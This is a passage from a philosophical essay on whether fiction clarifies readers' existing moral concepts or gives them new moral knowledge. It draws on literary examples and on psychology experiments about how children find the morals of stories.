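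This raises a moral question about what married people owe each other. A spouse who asks for nothing may be generous, but she may also be keeping herself out of a shared life, because couples often become close by wanting things together. A reader who had always thought it a virtue to want little could reasonably change her mind about some cases.

Carroll's clarificationism can explain this example. Readers need a concept of wanting to follow the story, and they find out what they think about wanting by judging the characters, much as they do with Helen and Henry in *Howards End*. They come to understand better what the concept covers, but they would have made most of the same judgments if asked beforehand.

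David Novitz suggested a case that looks more like a change in the concept itself, though it may just be a new belief. A reader of *Emma* comes to believe that pride leads to self-deception, and then begins to notice how proud people deceive themselves. Someone who learns that swans mate for life does not acquire a new concept of a swan, and the same may be true of this reader and pride. To find out, we could ask her about a man who has a very high opinion of himself but is completely honest about his faults. If she would still call him proud, her concept is unchanged and she has a new generalisation, which needs evidence; otherwise, her concept has changed.

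John herself is cautious about how often stories require new concepts. In *Moral imagination, fiction, and meaning-making*, she discusses Percival Everett's story "The Appropriation of Cultures". Daniel, a young black man in South Carolina, is playing guitar with a jazz group when some white students shout at him to play "Dixie", a song he grew up hating. He plays it slowly and sings it as if it were his own, and the audience hears a black Southerner remembering his home. John does not find the song's new meaning conceptually radical, because it is fairly obvious that the South has long been home to Daniel's family. She also thinks that moral truths are often "staring us in the face". Readers who picture themselves among the embarrassed students may ask who they think belongs in a place, but they can do so with concepts they already have.

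### Heemskerk on features without names

In *Aesthetic Alchemy*, Heemskerk (2021) makes a bolder proposal, about parts of concepts. People sort things by their features. For example, frogs have longer back legs than toads, and someone who can tell the two apart has stored two different leg shapes, though she would use the word "leg" for both. Heemskerk calls such features sub-lexical because they are too fine for words to distinguish.

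Heemskerk sides with psychologists who think that people make new features when they need them, against theorists who think that everyone has a fixed set, either inborn or complete early in life. A person who takes up botany gets faster and more accurate at telling leaves apart, and the simplest explanation is that she has stored new shapes. She could in principle describe each leaf with a complicated combination of old features, but she would have to work through the combination every time she saw the leaf, whereas making a new feature takes effort only once.

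These psychologists assume that new features come from looking at objects. Heemskerk thinks that reading can produce them too, because it calls up something like perception. In one experiment, people judged whether things had certain properties. They took longer to confirm that a blender is loud if they had just confirmed that cranberries are tart than if they had just confirmed that leaves rustle. People show a similar delay when they switch from one sense to another in actual perception.

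Writers can use these half-perceptions by taking information away or by combining things. Wallace Stevens does the first when he writes that a blackbird flying out of sight "marked the edge / Of one of many circles", which leaves the reader with the shape of a flight and almost nothing of the bird. Thomas Pynchon does the second when he describes the sound of hoofbeats coming through a metal speaker across a hundred yards of oil drums. To hear this in her head, a reader has to let each part of the description alter the others. Heemskerk says that readers of such passages first feel resistance and then a sense of having gained something they cannot put into words. If they linger over the passage, they may store the new feature and use it later.

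Heemskerk rightly calls the claim "wholly speculative". The blender experiment suggests that reading involves something like perception, but it does not show that readers of Stevens remember a new shape or sort anything differently afterwards. Heemskerk gives no concrete example of someone learning to draw a distinction in this way, and argues that we should expect this because creative people often cannot say where their ideas come from. That makes the proposal hard to test through readers' reports, but an experimenter could check whether people who had read a passage became quicker at telling certain sounds or movements apart.

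None of Heemskerk's examples is moral either. The nearest is a beer glass in Sartre's *Nausea*, which leaves the narrator with a fear he cannot explain. Uriah Heep in *David Copperfield* would be a moral example. He has damp, cold hands, and he constantly tells people how humble he is, writhing as he says it. Plenty of readers have since recognised the same thing in a colleague who thanks everyone too much. "False modesty" does not quite describe it, because Heep's humility also contains a threat, so people who want to be exact say that the colleague is like Uriah Heep.

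If these readers have learned to recognise Heep's mixture of humility, resentment and flattery, Carroll cannot easily say that they could recognise it all along. They had met each trait before, but many of them could not have picked out the combination. But they did not learn its moral significance from Dickens. They dislike Heep because they already object to people who flatter those they mean to ruin.

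### Congdon on wrongs without a name

Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* is about how people find words for moral experience. He thinks experience can have moral meaning before anyone can express it, as when a person is uneasy about a practice that everyone around her accepts. To articulate this meaning is to form new words and concepts that let people share it. A symposium on the website Syndicate gives "genocide", "racism", "hate speech" and "sexual harassment" as his examples of recently developed moral concepts.

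Congdon also uses E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*. Maurice and Clive fall in love at Cambridge before the First World War, when almost the only words they have for it are condemnatory. Maurice later tells his doctor that he is "an unspeakable of the Oscar Wilde sort". With Clive, he has to work out for himself what they feel and what they might do about it.

In Congdon's view, working this out both discloses something that was already there and helps to make it what it becomes. Kristina Gehrman, a contributor to the symposium, adds that doing so makes new actions possible. Once the two men think of their bond as love, each can consider writing a love letter or being faithful, actions he could not have intended under those descriptions before. Congdon replies that Maurice may find out what a love letter is only by writing one.

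This is awkward for Carroll because people can clarify only what they already know, at least implicitly. If Congdon is right, part of what Maurice comes to know did not exist until he and Clive put it into words. The view of Congdon's opponent Michele Moody-Adams would suit Carroll better. She argues that the basic concepts people need in order to condemn the subordination of women, such as justice, equality and dignity, have always existed in principle, but that people misinterpreted them for most of history. Similarly, one could say that Maurice comes to see that the familiar concept of love applies to him, which Carroll would call reclassification.

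Both descriptions seem partly right. Maurice uses an old concept, and the discovery would not move him so much if "love" did not mean for him what it means for everyone else. But he does more than give an existing feeling a better name, since the discovery changes how he and Clive treat each other.

Maurice is a character, however, and readers do not automatically gain what he gains. Forster finished a first version in 1914, but the novel was published only in 1971, after his death. It ends with Maurice and another man, Alec, choosing to live together. A gay reader who had only come across gay men in stories of blackmail and suicide could have got the idea from it that he might try to share his life with another man. This fits Bailin's suggestion that works of art can help people create ideals as well as clarify the ones they have.

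The other examples give less support to the idea that fiction is a source of new concepts. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in the 1940s, and American activists began to speak of "sexual harassment" in the 1970s after women compared their experiences at work. Neither concept depended on fiction. Congdon shows that people can acquire moral concepts that are new to everybody, but in most of his cases they do so through politics and conversation.

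New words can also make things worse. Gehrman mentions critics who think marriage is unjust to women and fear that same-sex marriage has extended the reach of marriage when it might have helped to reform it. People could not know which would happen until same-sex marriage existed. Congdon agrees that forming concepts that distort what is good is more than an intellectual mistake, because people start to live by them.

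### Are new concepts made out of old ones?

Gaslighting is a new moral concept that came from fiction. In Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and the films based on it, a husband hides things and tells his wife that she has lost them. When she notices the lamps growing dim, he lets her think she is imagining it, though he has caused it by lighting the gas upstairs. Decades later, "gaslighting" became a common word for making people doubt their own minds in order to control them.

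This definition contains no unfamiliar ideas. Everyone in Hamilton's first audience knew what it was to deceive someone, to doubt one's own memory and to control another person, so Carroll might say that the play only combined ideas they already had. But many concepts that people have to learn are made of familiar parts. A child who can divide has everything she needs to understand what a prime number is, but she does not have the concept until she or her teacher puts the parts together.

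A more useful test is how the person sorted cases before the story. If she already treated certain cases alike but could not say why, a story that makes the reason clear to her has clarified a concept she had, as happens with most readers of "Wants". If she begins to treat them alike only afterwards, she has acquired a concept, even if it is made up of concepts she already had. Before seeing *Gas Light*, a playgoer might have grouped the husband's tricks with an adulterer's lies about working late. Afterwards she might group them with the behaviour of a manager who denies giving instructions until his assistant thinks she is losing her memory, and she might see that the adulterer is doing something else.

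Some playgoers would already have seen the resemblance, so the same play could clarify a concept for one person and supply it to another. But even people who acquire the concept from the play do not get all of it there. They condemn the husband because they already think it wrong to torment someone, or at least because they feel for his wife. A playgoer without such beliefs or feelings could learn to recognise gaslighting just as reliably, but might regard it as a useful technique.

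## When clarification changes a reader's mind

The playgoer who watched Hansberry's play left the theatre believing that the housing on her own street was unjust. Before the play, she would have said there was nothing wrong with her street. If her new belief is true and she has good reasons for it, it seems to be new moral knowledge. Yet she was an example of clarification, which is not supposed to give readers new moral propositions.

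Baccarini notes that *Narrative Art and Moral Knowledge* (Conolly and Haydar 2001) discusses whether clarification brings only better understanding or new propositions as well. He admits that clarification sometimes leads to "important revisions". Someone who comes to understand discrimination better may start to see it in arrangements she used to think fair, and she then seems to believe something new about them.

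### What Carroll denies

Carroll hedged his denial from the start, writing in 1998 that clarificationists do not claim that "in the standard case, we acquire interesting, new propositional knowledge". This leaves room for unusual cases and for uninteresting propositions. The playgoer's belief about her street would interest a black family who wanted to buy a house there, even if it might not interest a moral philosopher.

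By 2002, in "The Wheel of Virtue", Carroll was defending propositional knowledge about our concepts. "Virtue requires both imagination and practicality" is a proposition that a reader can work out from *Howards End*. In his 2011 essay on *Sunset Boulevard*, he went further and treated the film as an argument for a thesis. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Narrative, Emotion, and Insight*, the anthology containing that essay, he interprets the work, extracts a claim that it endorses, and evaluates the claim philosophically.

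This is why Harold classes Carroll's 2011 view as "strong" cognitivism, though the label does not fit perfectly. Harold describes propositional knowledge as a true proposition for which the literary work itself provides warrant, but in Carroll's account most of the evidence is in the audience's memories and intuitions.

That part of Carroll's view has hardly changed since 1998. Readers reason from what they brought with them, even when they reach a conclusion they had never considered. So instead of denying that readers gain new moral propositions, Carroll could deny only that they gain new moral premises. This view would be more defensible and would still conflict with many acquisition accounts.

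### The geometry lesson

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The given square has sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, so the new one must have an area of eight. The boy says confidently that the sides should be twice as long. Socrates gets him to see that this would make the area sixteen. The boy then tries three feet, which would make the area nine, and admits that he does not know.

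Socrates puts four of the original squares together to make a large one, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square, which has an area of 4, into two halves with an area of 2 each. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 8. The side they were looking for is therefore the diagonal of the original square, about 2.83 feet long.

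Socrates insists that he has taught the boy nothing and has only asked questions. This is hard to accept, because Socrates drew the diagonals, which the boy would probably never have thought of. The boy's belief is also new, since he had just given two other answers. But Socrates is right that the boy doesn't have to take anything on trust, because he can count the halves himself. A teacher can therefore lead someone to new knowledge without supplying any testimony or report of what has happened in the world.

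Plato suggests that the boy succeeds because his soul learned geometry before birth and is now recollecting it. On this theory, the boy literally knew the answer all along. Carroll has no such theory, so he needs another sense in which readers already know what a story clarifies.

It is more plausible that people implicitly know what they would say if asked than that they know everything that follows from what they know. On the second view, anyone who had grasped the axioms of arithmetic would know every theorem that follows from them. Cephalus meets the first standard, because he agrees at once that one should not return weapons to a madman. The boy does not, and neither does the playgoer if she would have answered that black families simply preferred to live elsewhere.

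Socrates adds that the boy's new opinions are still like a dream and he will need to answer the same questions many times, in different forms, before he knows the matter as well as anyone. This fits Carroll's emphasis on practice and suggests that clarification can follow acquisition. The playgoer might acquire a belief about her street in one evening and take years to understand what it implies about her children's school.

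Mistakes about moral questions are harder to detect than mistakes in geometry. When the boy guessed three feet, he could count the squares and find out that he was wrong. A novelist can lead a reader to a mistaken moral conclusion by steps that each seem reasonable, and the reader has no equally simple way to discover the mistake.

### One reader, three conclusions

Joan, a hypothetical reader who works in a hospital's personnel office, has just read Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. The narrator, Stevens, is an English butler who spent his best years serving Lord Darlington, a well-meaning peer who tried to help Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Joan comes away with three new beliefs, which have quite different kinds of support.

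| Subject | What Joan concludes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Her letters | She shares the blame for dismissing two cleaners | Principles she already held and facts she already knew |
| The peers | Some well-meaning British aristocrats share the blame for helping Hitler | A principle she already held and a historical fact she did not know |
| Service | Nobody should devote her life to another person's purposes, however good | Nothing she previously believed |

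Last year Joan's director decided to dismiss two cleaners because of their accents. Joan knew the reason and wrote the letters. She has long believed that such dismissals are unjust, and that anyone who knowingly helps with an injustice shares the blame. These beliefs imply that she shares the blame for the cleaners' dismissal, but she had always thought of it as the director's decision. In the novel, Darlington orders Stevens to dismiss two maids because they are Jewish. Stevens does so, and tells the housekeeper that their duty is to their employer's wishes. Joan is disgusted by this excuse, then recognises that she has been making the same one.

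Her belief about the letters is new, but she drew it entirely from things she already believed. Carroll can explain how she reached it, and his opponents can point out that she did not believe it before, which leaves them little to disagree about except the word "new". However, logic alone did not force her to blame herself. She could have kept her good opinion of her own conduct and decided that people who follow orders are not to blame after all. The novel made this harder by showing her how the excuse sounds when someone else uses it.

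Joan already thought that influential people should find out what a tyrant is doing before they help him. Her conclusion about the peers also depends on a historical fact she did not know, which is that some British aristocrats had courted Hitler's envoy Joachim von Ribbentrop, who visits Darlington's house in the novel. Ishiguro invented Darlington, so Joan has to trust that the character has a historical basis, or look it up. If she looks it up, she will find that the Marquess of Londonderry entertained Ribbentrop in Northern Ireland in 1936. The novel has therefore supplied a factual premise, though not a moral one. Carroll has no reason to deny this, but he cannot say that Joan merely rearranged what she knew.

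The conclusion about service is the hardest for him. Near the end of the novel, Stevens sits on a pier and reflects that he cannot even claim to have made his own mistakes. Joan had always admired her grandmother for keeping house for a priest for forty years, but now she thinks her grandmother should not have done it. None of Joan's earlier beliefs implied this, and at least one contradicted it.

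A clarificationist might suggest that Joan had believed all along that people should direct their own lives. There could be evidence for this if, say, she once urged her daughter not to give up a degree for a boyfriend's career. In that case, Joan has connected two beliefs, much as she did with the letters. But if the only evidence for the hidden belief is that Joan changed her mind, clarificationists could explain any change of mind this way, and their view would be true whatever happened to readers.

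If there was no hidden belief, Joan needs some other justification for her new thought, and the novel gives her little. Stevens feels regret largely because Darlington's cause was bad, but her grandmother's priest may have been a good man doing useful work, and her grandmother may have chosen the job gladly. Nannicelli counts knowing how to ask the right questions as part of moral understanding, and Joan might do better to treat her new thought as a question. She could ask her mother whether her grandmother had wanted to do anything else.

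### Patriots and creditors

Baccarini's example of patriotism combines conclusions of different kinds. It concerns Oliver Stone's 1989 film *Born on the Fourth of July*, in which Ron Kovic volunteers to fight in Vietnam, comes home paralysed and becomes a protester. Baccarini's viewer at first thinks that patriots support their country whenever it calls on them. By the end she thinks the real patriots are people like Kovic, not those who support their country blindly.

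The viewer could probably have worked out for herself that a protester can be a patriot. She thinks of patriotism as love of one's country, and she knows that love for someone can lead people to oppose what he does. She may have hidden her father's car keys when he was drunk. Once she sees that Kovic protests out of a similar concern for his country, her existing beliefs imply that he is a patriot. To decide whether he is also right about the war, she needs facts about Vietnam. The film draws on Kovic's memoir, which gives her some reason to trust it, but it cannot show her how typical his experiences were.

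It does not follow that people who support their country blindly are not patriots. To conclude that, the viewer would have to believe that truly loving a person requires caring how he behaves, and most people don't believe this. A mother who defends her son whatever he does may be foolish, but she loves him. Most viewers would also call the young Kovic a patriot when he enlists without asking whether the war is just. A viewer who comes to deny this has adopted a new ideal of patriotism, which may well be better but was not part of her old concept.

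Clarification can also lead a reader to give up a belief. Baccarini suggests that *The Merchant of Venice* clarifies two principles, "Judge not, lest ye be judged" and "All persons should be given their due". Shylock has lent money on a bond that entitles him to a pound of Antonio's flesh if the loan is not repaid. A spectator who believed without qualification that people should get what they are owed sees what that could require, and finds it unacceptable. Baccarini thinks the play also shows how to understand the second principle so that it is compatible with not judging others too harshly.

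The spectator who narrows her principle in this way has changed her mind using only her own verdict on an invented case. It makes little difference whether we call this refining her old belief or replacing it. She may also go further than the characters, who hear a speech about mercy and soon afterward defeat Shylock, take much of his property and make him become a Christian.

### DePaul on formative experience

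Some philosophers think that experience can change people's moral outlook far more radically than this. Michael DePaul proposed one such view in *Balance and Refinement* (1993), which Baccarini discusses at length. DePaul accepts reflective equilibrium as the only rational method in ethics. He thinks it would be irrational for someone who has used it to reach a coherent set of beliefs to adopt a different set, or to stay neutral between that set and its rivals.

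He also thinks people usually apply the method too conservatively. They try to keep as many of their beliefs as possible, so they end up with a tidier version of the outlook they started with. The method also takes no account of a person's experience. A recluse could make all her beliefs about marriage cohere without ever having met a married couple.

DePaul therefore adds formative experience, which trains a person's moral sensibility. He compares such a person to a horse trainer who, after years of watching horses run, sees nuances in their movements that other people miss. Nobody can live through every formative experience, but art can stand in for some of them. Baccarini objects that the comparison is misleading, because the trainer's perception improves gradually, while DePaul has radical moral changes in mind.

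Radical changes can be for the worse. Someone who wanted to test her condemnation of Nazism might go to Nazi meetings and watch *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film of the 1934 Nuremberg rally, and come to enjoy what she saw. DePaul leaves each person to judge, by her own standards, whether she has had enough formative experience and whether more would corrupt her.

Baccarini replies that this advice would keep everyone's outlook as it is. People's present beliefs imply that opposing outlooks are wrong, so by their own standards they should avoid anything that might convert them. A liberal would have good reason to avoid *Triumph of the Will*, and a Nazi would have equally good reason to avoid *The Great Dictator*, Charlie Chaplin's satire on Hitler. Baccarini adds that people often cannot choose their formative experiences, since life, and sometimes art, surprises them.

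### The slaughterhouse and the surgery

Christopher Cowley, whose 2008 book on medical ethics Baccarini also discusses, is interested in disputes that argument has failed to settle. In one example, a vegetarian and a meat-eater have told each other all the relevant facts and run out of arguments. The vegetarian then invites the meat-eater to a slaughterhouse. She hopes her friend will connect the living animal with the packaged meat in the butcher's shop "at a deeper than merely intellectual level".

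Baccarini thinks the meat-eater's failure was intellectual. She believed that it is wrong to hurt harmless creatures and knew where meat comes from, but she had not drawn the conclusion. The visit focused her attention and made her beliefs vivid enough for her to draw it. On this description, she is like Joan with her letters, and Carroll's theory easily covers her case.

But Baccarini has changed the example. If the two friends had exhausted their arguments, the vegetarian would surely have mentioned that it is wrong to hurt harmless creatures and that slaughterhouses hurt them. The meat-eater must have had an answer, perhaps that animals' pain matters much less than people's. If she gives up this answer at the slaughterhouse, she has done more than draw an inference she had overlooked. Some meat-eaters probably fit Baccarini's description and others Cowley's.

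Cowley's other example is about corruption. A doctor with strong humanitarian ideals goes to work in an area where most of his patients belong to ethnic minorities. After a while he begins to see them as lazy, resentful and sexist, and feels drawn to racism. Cowley thinks the doctor can refuse to endorse this new way of seeing them, because he still cherishes his ideals.

Baccarini identifies several resources that enable the doctor to refuse. He can look up how common the behaviour is in these communities and in his own, and what social conditions might explain it. He can ask whether racism fits with his other beliefs. He can also examine his motives, and may realise that he is hurt because his patients were less grateful than he had hoped. If he becomes a racist without doing any of this, he is to blame for it.

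Baccarini concludes from this case that people should check formative experiences against everything else they know and revise their beliefs gradually. Experiences of art need more checking than real-life experiences because a reader sees the subject only from the author's perspective. Like the doctor, she has to ask whether her reaction is proper, but she also has to ask whether the work gives an accurate view of its subject. Baccarini agrees with Young that readers can test such perspectives, and thinks that our knowledge of what the Nazis did justifies us in accepting Chaplin's perspective and rejecting Riefenstahl's.

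### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Some people change their minds suddenly and, it seems, for good reason. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, discusses Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed executions were sometimes justified because they helped society progress. Then he saw a man guillotined in Paris, and when he heard the head fall into the box, he understood that no theory of progress could justify the execution.

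Hutton argues that Tolstoy changed his mind because of his horror at the execution. The horror presented the execution as wrong, he came to believe that it was wrong, and he gave up his theory because it conflicted with this belief. He already knew that guillotines cut off heads, and a friend who merely reminded him of it during an argument about progress would not have changed his mind.

Some philosophers deny that anyone is converted in this way, but Hutton finds the denial ad hoc. Carroll has a better reply, which is that a person's moral stock includes emotional dispositions as well as beliefs. Tolstoy must have been disposed to feel horror at such a sight before he went to Paris, and he wrote that he would now rely on "the instincts of my own soul". So one part of his moral stock overruled another. This is a fair point, but it concedes a good deal, because a disposition to feel horror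 is not a premise from which anything follows. If Tolstoy's horror gave him a reason to think that executions are wrong, he gained both the reason and the belief that day.

It is not obvious that horror gives people such a reason. A medical student may feel horror at her first amputation, though the operation is not wrong. Hutton answers that emotions justify moral beliefs only when there are no defeaters, meaning reasons to distrust the emotion in a particular case. Even someone whose emotions often mislead her will form few false beliefs if she notices most of the defeaters. The medical student knows that the operation will save the patient's life. Cowley's doctor knows, or can find out, that hurt pride is affecting how he sees his patients. The meat-eater at the slaughterhouse should ask whether the animals' suffering upset her or only the blood did.

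Defeaters may be harder to notice in fiction than in life. A film-maker can leave out the victim and withhold the fact that would have changed viewers' reactions. So audiences especially need information from outside the story.

### Conservatism against corruption

In *Art, Moral Understanding, Radical Changes* (2018), Baccarini defends a similar view against the objection that works of art can damage people's moral capacities as well as improve them. He argues that abstract reasoning is not enough in ethics and that refined moral judgment needs experience, but that art is only one source of moral learning. In his view, readers should compare what a work suggests with their other beliefs and experiences rather than passively accept it, so that the sources support and check each other. If the checking goes both ways, a novel can also count against a belief the reader already had.

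This matters because a reader's earlier beliefs may be worse than the story. Huckleberry Finn, whom Hutton also mentions, sincerely believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels that he can't. If he checked this feeling against his moral beliefs, he would conclude that it was a weakness, and he more or less does. He helps Jim anyway and expects to go to hell for it. A reader in the 1840s with Huck's beliefs and less affection for Jim could have used the same check to protect himself from every anti-slavery novel he read.

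Checking the facts and one's own motives is less conservative than checking a story against one's moral convictions. Cowley's doctor mainly needs statistics and some honesty about his pride, and neither would automatically favour what he already believed. The same checks might help a Nazi moved by a film about a Jewish family. He would suppress his sympathy if he asked only whether it fitted his principles, but if he asked whether Jews had really done what he blamed them for, he might discover that those principles rested on lies. These checks will not help everyone, because some people have cruel values and few mistaken beliefs about the facts.

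Readers cannot avoid the risk by ignoring their convictions. Someone who let every powerful story change her mind would become a humanitarian after reading *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and a supporter of the Klan after watching *The Birth of a Nation*. Clarificationism suits readers whose moral beliefs are mostly sound, since their new conclusions will usually be sound too. Readers with bad beliefs need something from outside their existing morality, or at least a feeling strong enough to override part of it, and they are the least likely to realise this.

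Baccarini's advice to revise gradually is a sensible compromise for many questions, but other people may suffer from the delay. A slaveholder who read *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1852 and carefully reconsidered his opinions over the next ten years would have kept people enslaved throughout. If the book made him doubt that slavery was right, he had reason enough to free them, even without being certain that it was wrong. Keeping them enslaved would have been a far greater wrong if his doubts were correct than freeing them would have been if his doubts were mistaken.

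## What a reader must already understand to get the moral of a story

According to the banality argument, readers can make sense of Raskolnikov, the student in *Crime and Punishment* who kills a pawnbroker and her half-sister with an axe, only if they already know that murder is wrong. Clarificationists and their rivals can agree that such readers do not learn this from Dostoevsky. They disagree about whether readers always already need the moral understanding that a story might seem to give them.

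### Lamarque's argument from what readers bring

Lamarque remarks in *Literary Form and Ethical Content* that the moral understanding readers bring to a work probably matters more to appreciating it than any they take away. Vidmar Jovanović finds in this remark an argument against learning from fiction. On this argument, a reader of Dostoevsky uses what she already knows about murder to admire how well he explores the psychology of guilt, and she finishes with no more moral knowledge than she had before.

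Lamarque also thinks that a lesson closely tied to the plot applies to hardly anyone outside the story, while a more general lesson is easy to find elsewhere. For example, the reader could have heard from her grandmother that nobody is above morality.

Lamarque's argument about what readers bring to a novel shows only that they cannot learn from it the beliefs they needed in order to understand it. They could still learn something else, just as a pianist with twenty years of training may learn a better way of playing one passage from a master class.

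Vidmar Jovanović replies that the knowledge readers bring can grow as they read, and suggests that people learn this way in every other field. A pupil needs arithmetic to follow an algebra lesson, but she can still learn something new from it. Similarly, readers of *The House of Mirth* may have only vague and scattered ideas about how women's position has changed. Lily Bart's story can bring these ideas together and help readers judge current disputes about equal pay.

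This kind of growth fits Carroll's view, but another of Vidmar Jovanović's examples fits it less well. Lily could regain her place in society by blackmailing Bertha Dorset, who ruined her reputation, but she refuses out of love for Lawrence Selden. A reader who values status above love might come to see such a choice as a real option for herself. The reader did not need to value love more highly to follow the story, so Lamarque's argument does not rule out her learning to do so from Wharton.

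Vidmar Jovanović thinks many lessons are neither too specific nor too general. Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, a penniless student, gets a letter from his mother saying that his sister will marry a prosperous man, partly for his sake. Few readers are penniless students, but many know what it is like when someone in a family gives up her own plans to support the others.

### Following, judging and carrying over

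How much moral understanding a reader needs depends on what she wants to do with the story. To follow the plot of *Crime and Punishment*, she has to know that Raskolnikov and the people around him think murder is wrong, but she does not have to think so herself. Modern audiences can follow Sophocles' *Antigone* without believing that the gods care whether anyone buries a corpse, because they can see that Antigone believes it. An intelligent psychopath could follow Dostoevsky in much the same way, so it is not quite true that the novel makes sense only to people who know that murder is wrong.

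A reader needs moral beliefs of her own to judge the characters. In *Crime and Punishment*, Luzhin slips a hundred-rouble note into Sonya's pocket and then accuses her of stealing it. Anyone who objects to false accusations will condemn him. Sonya is harder to judge, because she has become a prostitute to feed her stepmother's children. A reader in 1866 might have thought that all prostitutes were wicked. If she also thought that people should help hungry children, she already had the beliefs she needed to judge Sonya more fairly, but she might not have reached that judgment without reading the novel.

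To apply the lesson to her own life, the reader must also work out which features of the story matter. Raskolnikov's theory that extraordinary men may break the rules matters, while his use of an axe does not. Someone who sees this might recognise a milder case in a brilliant surgeon who thinks only other surgeons need the safety checklist. Many readers could condemn Raskolnikov without making the connection. Hills's definition of understanding requires this ability to deal with a similar but not identical case, and psychologists have tested something close to it in children.

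### Do children find the intended moral?

In 1993, William Bennett, a former US education secretary, published *The Book of Virtues*, an anthology of moral tales. He and other advocates of "character education" say that children need to hear such stories to become morally literate. According to the review *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, this approach assumes that the moral truth is in the text for a "morally novice child" to reproduce. This is the simplest form of an acquisition account. Narvaez (2002) questions this assumption because of what psychologists know about how people understand texts and moral ideas.

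Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999), reported in *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*. They tested 50 third graders and 54 fifth graders, whose average ages were eight and a half and nearly eleven, and 28 adults from university classes. The researchers wrote four stories in which a child faces a moral choice and makes the right one. The children listened to each story on tape while reading along, and answered ten true-or-false questions about it. They then chose which of four very short new stories had the same message. The correct story had different characters and events, while the others shared the original's events, characters or setting but not its theme.

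| Story | What the main character does | Third graders who chose correctly | Fifth graders | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kim" | Returns the extra change a cashier gave her | 14% | 59% | 100% |
| "Jed" | Does his duties at home despite a temptation | 18% | 40% | 75% |
| "Malcolm" | Tells the truth about a friend suspected of arson | 10% | 48% | 93% |
| "California" | Holds a gate shut through a stormy night to save the town's cattle | 2% | 35% | 96% |
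| All four | | 11% | 45% | 91% |

A child guessing at random would have been right about 25% of the time. The third graders did worse because they were drawn to the story with the same events. After "Kim", for instance, they tended to choose another story about getting change.

The researchers also asked everyone to pick the best two messages from a list of seven or eight for each story. Third graders picked 2.7 of the eight right answers on average, compared with a little over two expected from guessing. They seem to have had more trouble rejecting wrong messages than accepting right ones. With "California", the three age groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the right messages fitted. But younger children were more attracted to wrong messages, such as the warning after "Kim" that you might get caught if you keep the money.

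The gap between the age groups remained when the researchers took reading comprehension into account. So children can follow a story reasonably well and still miss its intended moral. But the experiment shows neither clarification nor acquisition, because the researchers did not measure the children's moral understanding before and after the stories. A child who chose the wrong match for "Kim" may already have known that she should return extra change.

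The results still count against the simple acquisition account, since a child will not learn a story's message if she thinks the story is about something else. They also give Lamarque some support. Narvaez and colleagues suspect that children's moral development limits which morals they find in stories. They cite an earlier experiment in which people with more advanced moral reasoning were better at remembering the sophisticated moral arguments in some stories. These people also "remembered" sophisticated arguments that were not there, so they had supplied part of what they took from the stories.

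But the children may have lacked something other than moral understanding. Narvaez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the younger children missed the message, forgot it, could not put it into words, or could not generalise or apply it. A child who struggles to generalise would presumably also struggle with a story about the benefits of exercise.

Even younger children can draw a moral that is far too narrow. Walker and Lombrozo (2017), in *Explaining the moral of the story*, describe a study by Mares and Acosta in which five-year-olds watched a television programme about a three-legged dog. The other characters fear the dog at first and later accept him. The programme was supposed to teach tolerance of social differences, but children concluded that you should be kind to three-legged dogs. This is true, and it was more likely to be new to a five-year-old than the intended lesson.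 If it was new to them, the children acquired a moral belief from the programme, but not one that would help a disabled classmate.

Animal characters may make it harder for children to apply a story's lesson to themselves. A child who hears about a generous bear has to realise that the lesson also applies to her. *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025), a research summary from the National University of Singapore, reports earlier findings that moral stories about human-like animals do less to encourage helpful behaviour than stories about people.

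### Asking children why

Walker and Lombrozo tested whether five- and six-year-olds would be better at getting the moral of a story if asked to explain what happened in it. In their first experiment, 48 children listened to a picture book. In one of the books, a boy called Jocko visits a town of tall people, who laugh at him for being different and later make friends with him. The experimenter paused halfway through and at the end to ask half the children questions like "why was Jocko sad?" and the rest questions like "was Jocko sad?" Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

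The children who had to explain favoured the lesson over plot details in an average of 2.7 out of four tests, compared with 1.8 for the others. They remembered the story no better, so the difference was probably not just due to closer attention.

The second experiment, with 96 children, added a problem from real life and a group whom the experimenter simply told the lesson. Half of the children had heard about families who combine their favourite colours to make a painting for a queen. The experimenter told them about going to buy birthday flowers with a brother. Each had one dollar, and a small bunch cost one dollar while a big one cost two. Children who suggested pooling the money had applied the lesson.

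| What the experimenter did during the story | Average score out of 5 | Children who stated the lesson when asked | Children who applied it to real life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked why things happened | 3.6 | 41% | 84% |
| Told children the lesson | 3.0 | 34% | 72% |
| Asked whether things happened | 2.9 | 13% | 63% |

The children who explained scored significantly higher overall than both other groups, but on the real-life problem they did significantly better only than the children who answered yes-or-no questions. Only 9% of their explanations at the end of the story related to the lesson. Trying to explain seems to have helped even when the explanation missed the lesson.

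Walker and Lombrozo conclude that children of this age can find the moral of a story but usually don't. They compare explaining to a thought experiment, since both let people draw new conclusions from what they already know. Their experiment comes closer than the others to showing clarification, because the question "why was Jocko sad?" gave the children no information, so they had to use what they already knew about being left out. Their conclusions may still have been new to them, as the playgoer's was after *A Raisin in the Sun*.

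But the experiment shows the effect of the questions, not of the stories, because every child who faced the flower problem had first heard a story. Most children solved the problem even in the group that did worst, and some of them would surely have thought of pooling two dollars without hearing about the queen's painters.

Walker and Lombrozo also describe a longer programme, in which teachers discussed the themes of stories with second and third graders over fourteen lessons. Afterwards the children could state the morals they had discussed, but they could not find the moral of a new story or apply one to real life. They had probably learned some moral propositions, or at least sentences, without gaining much of the understanding that Hills describes.

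### Do stories about lying make children honest?

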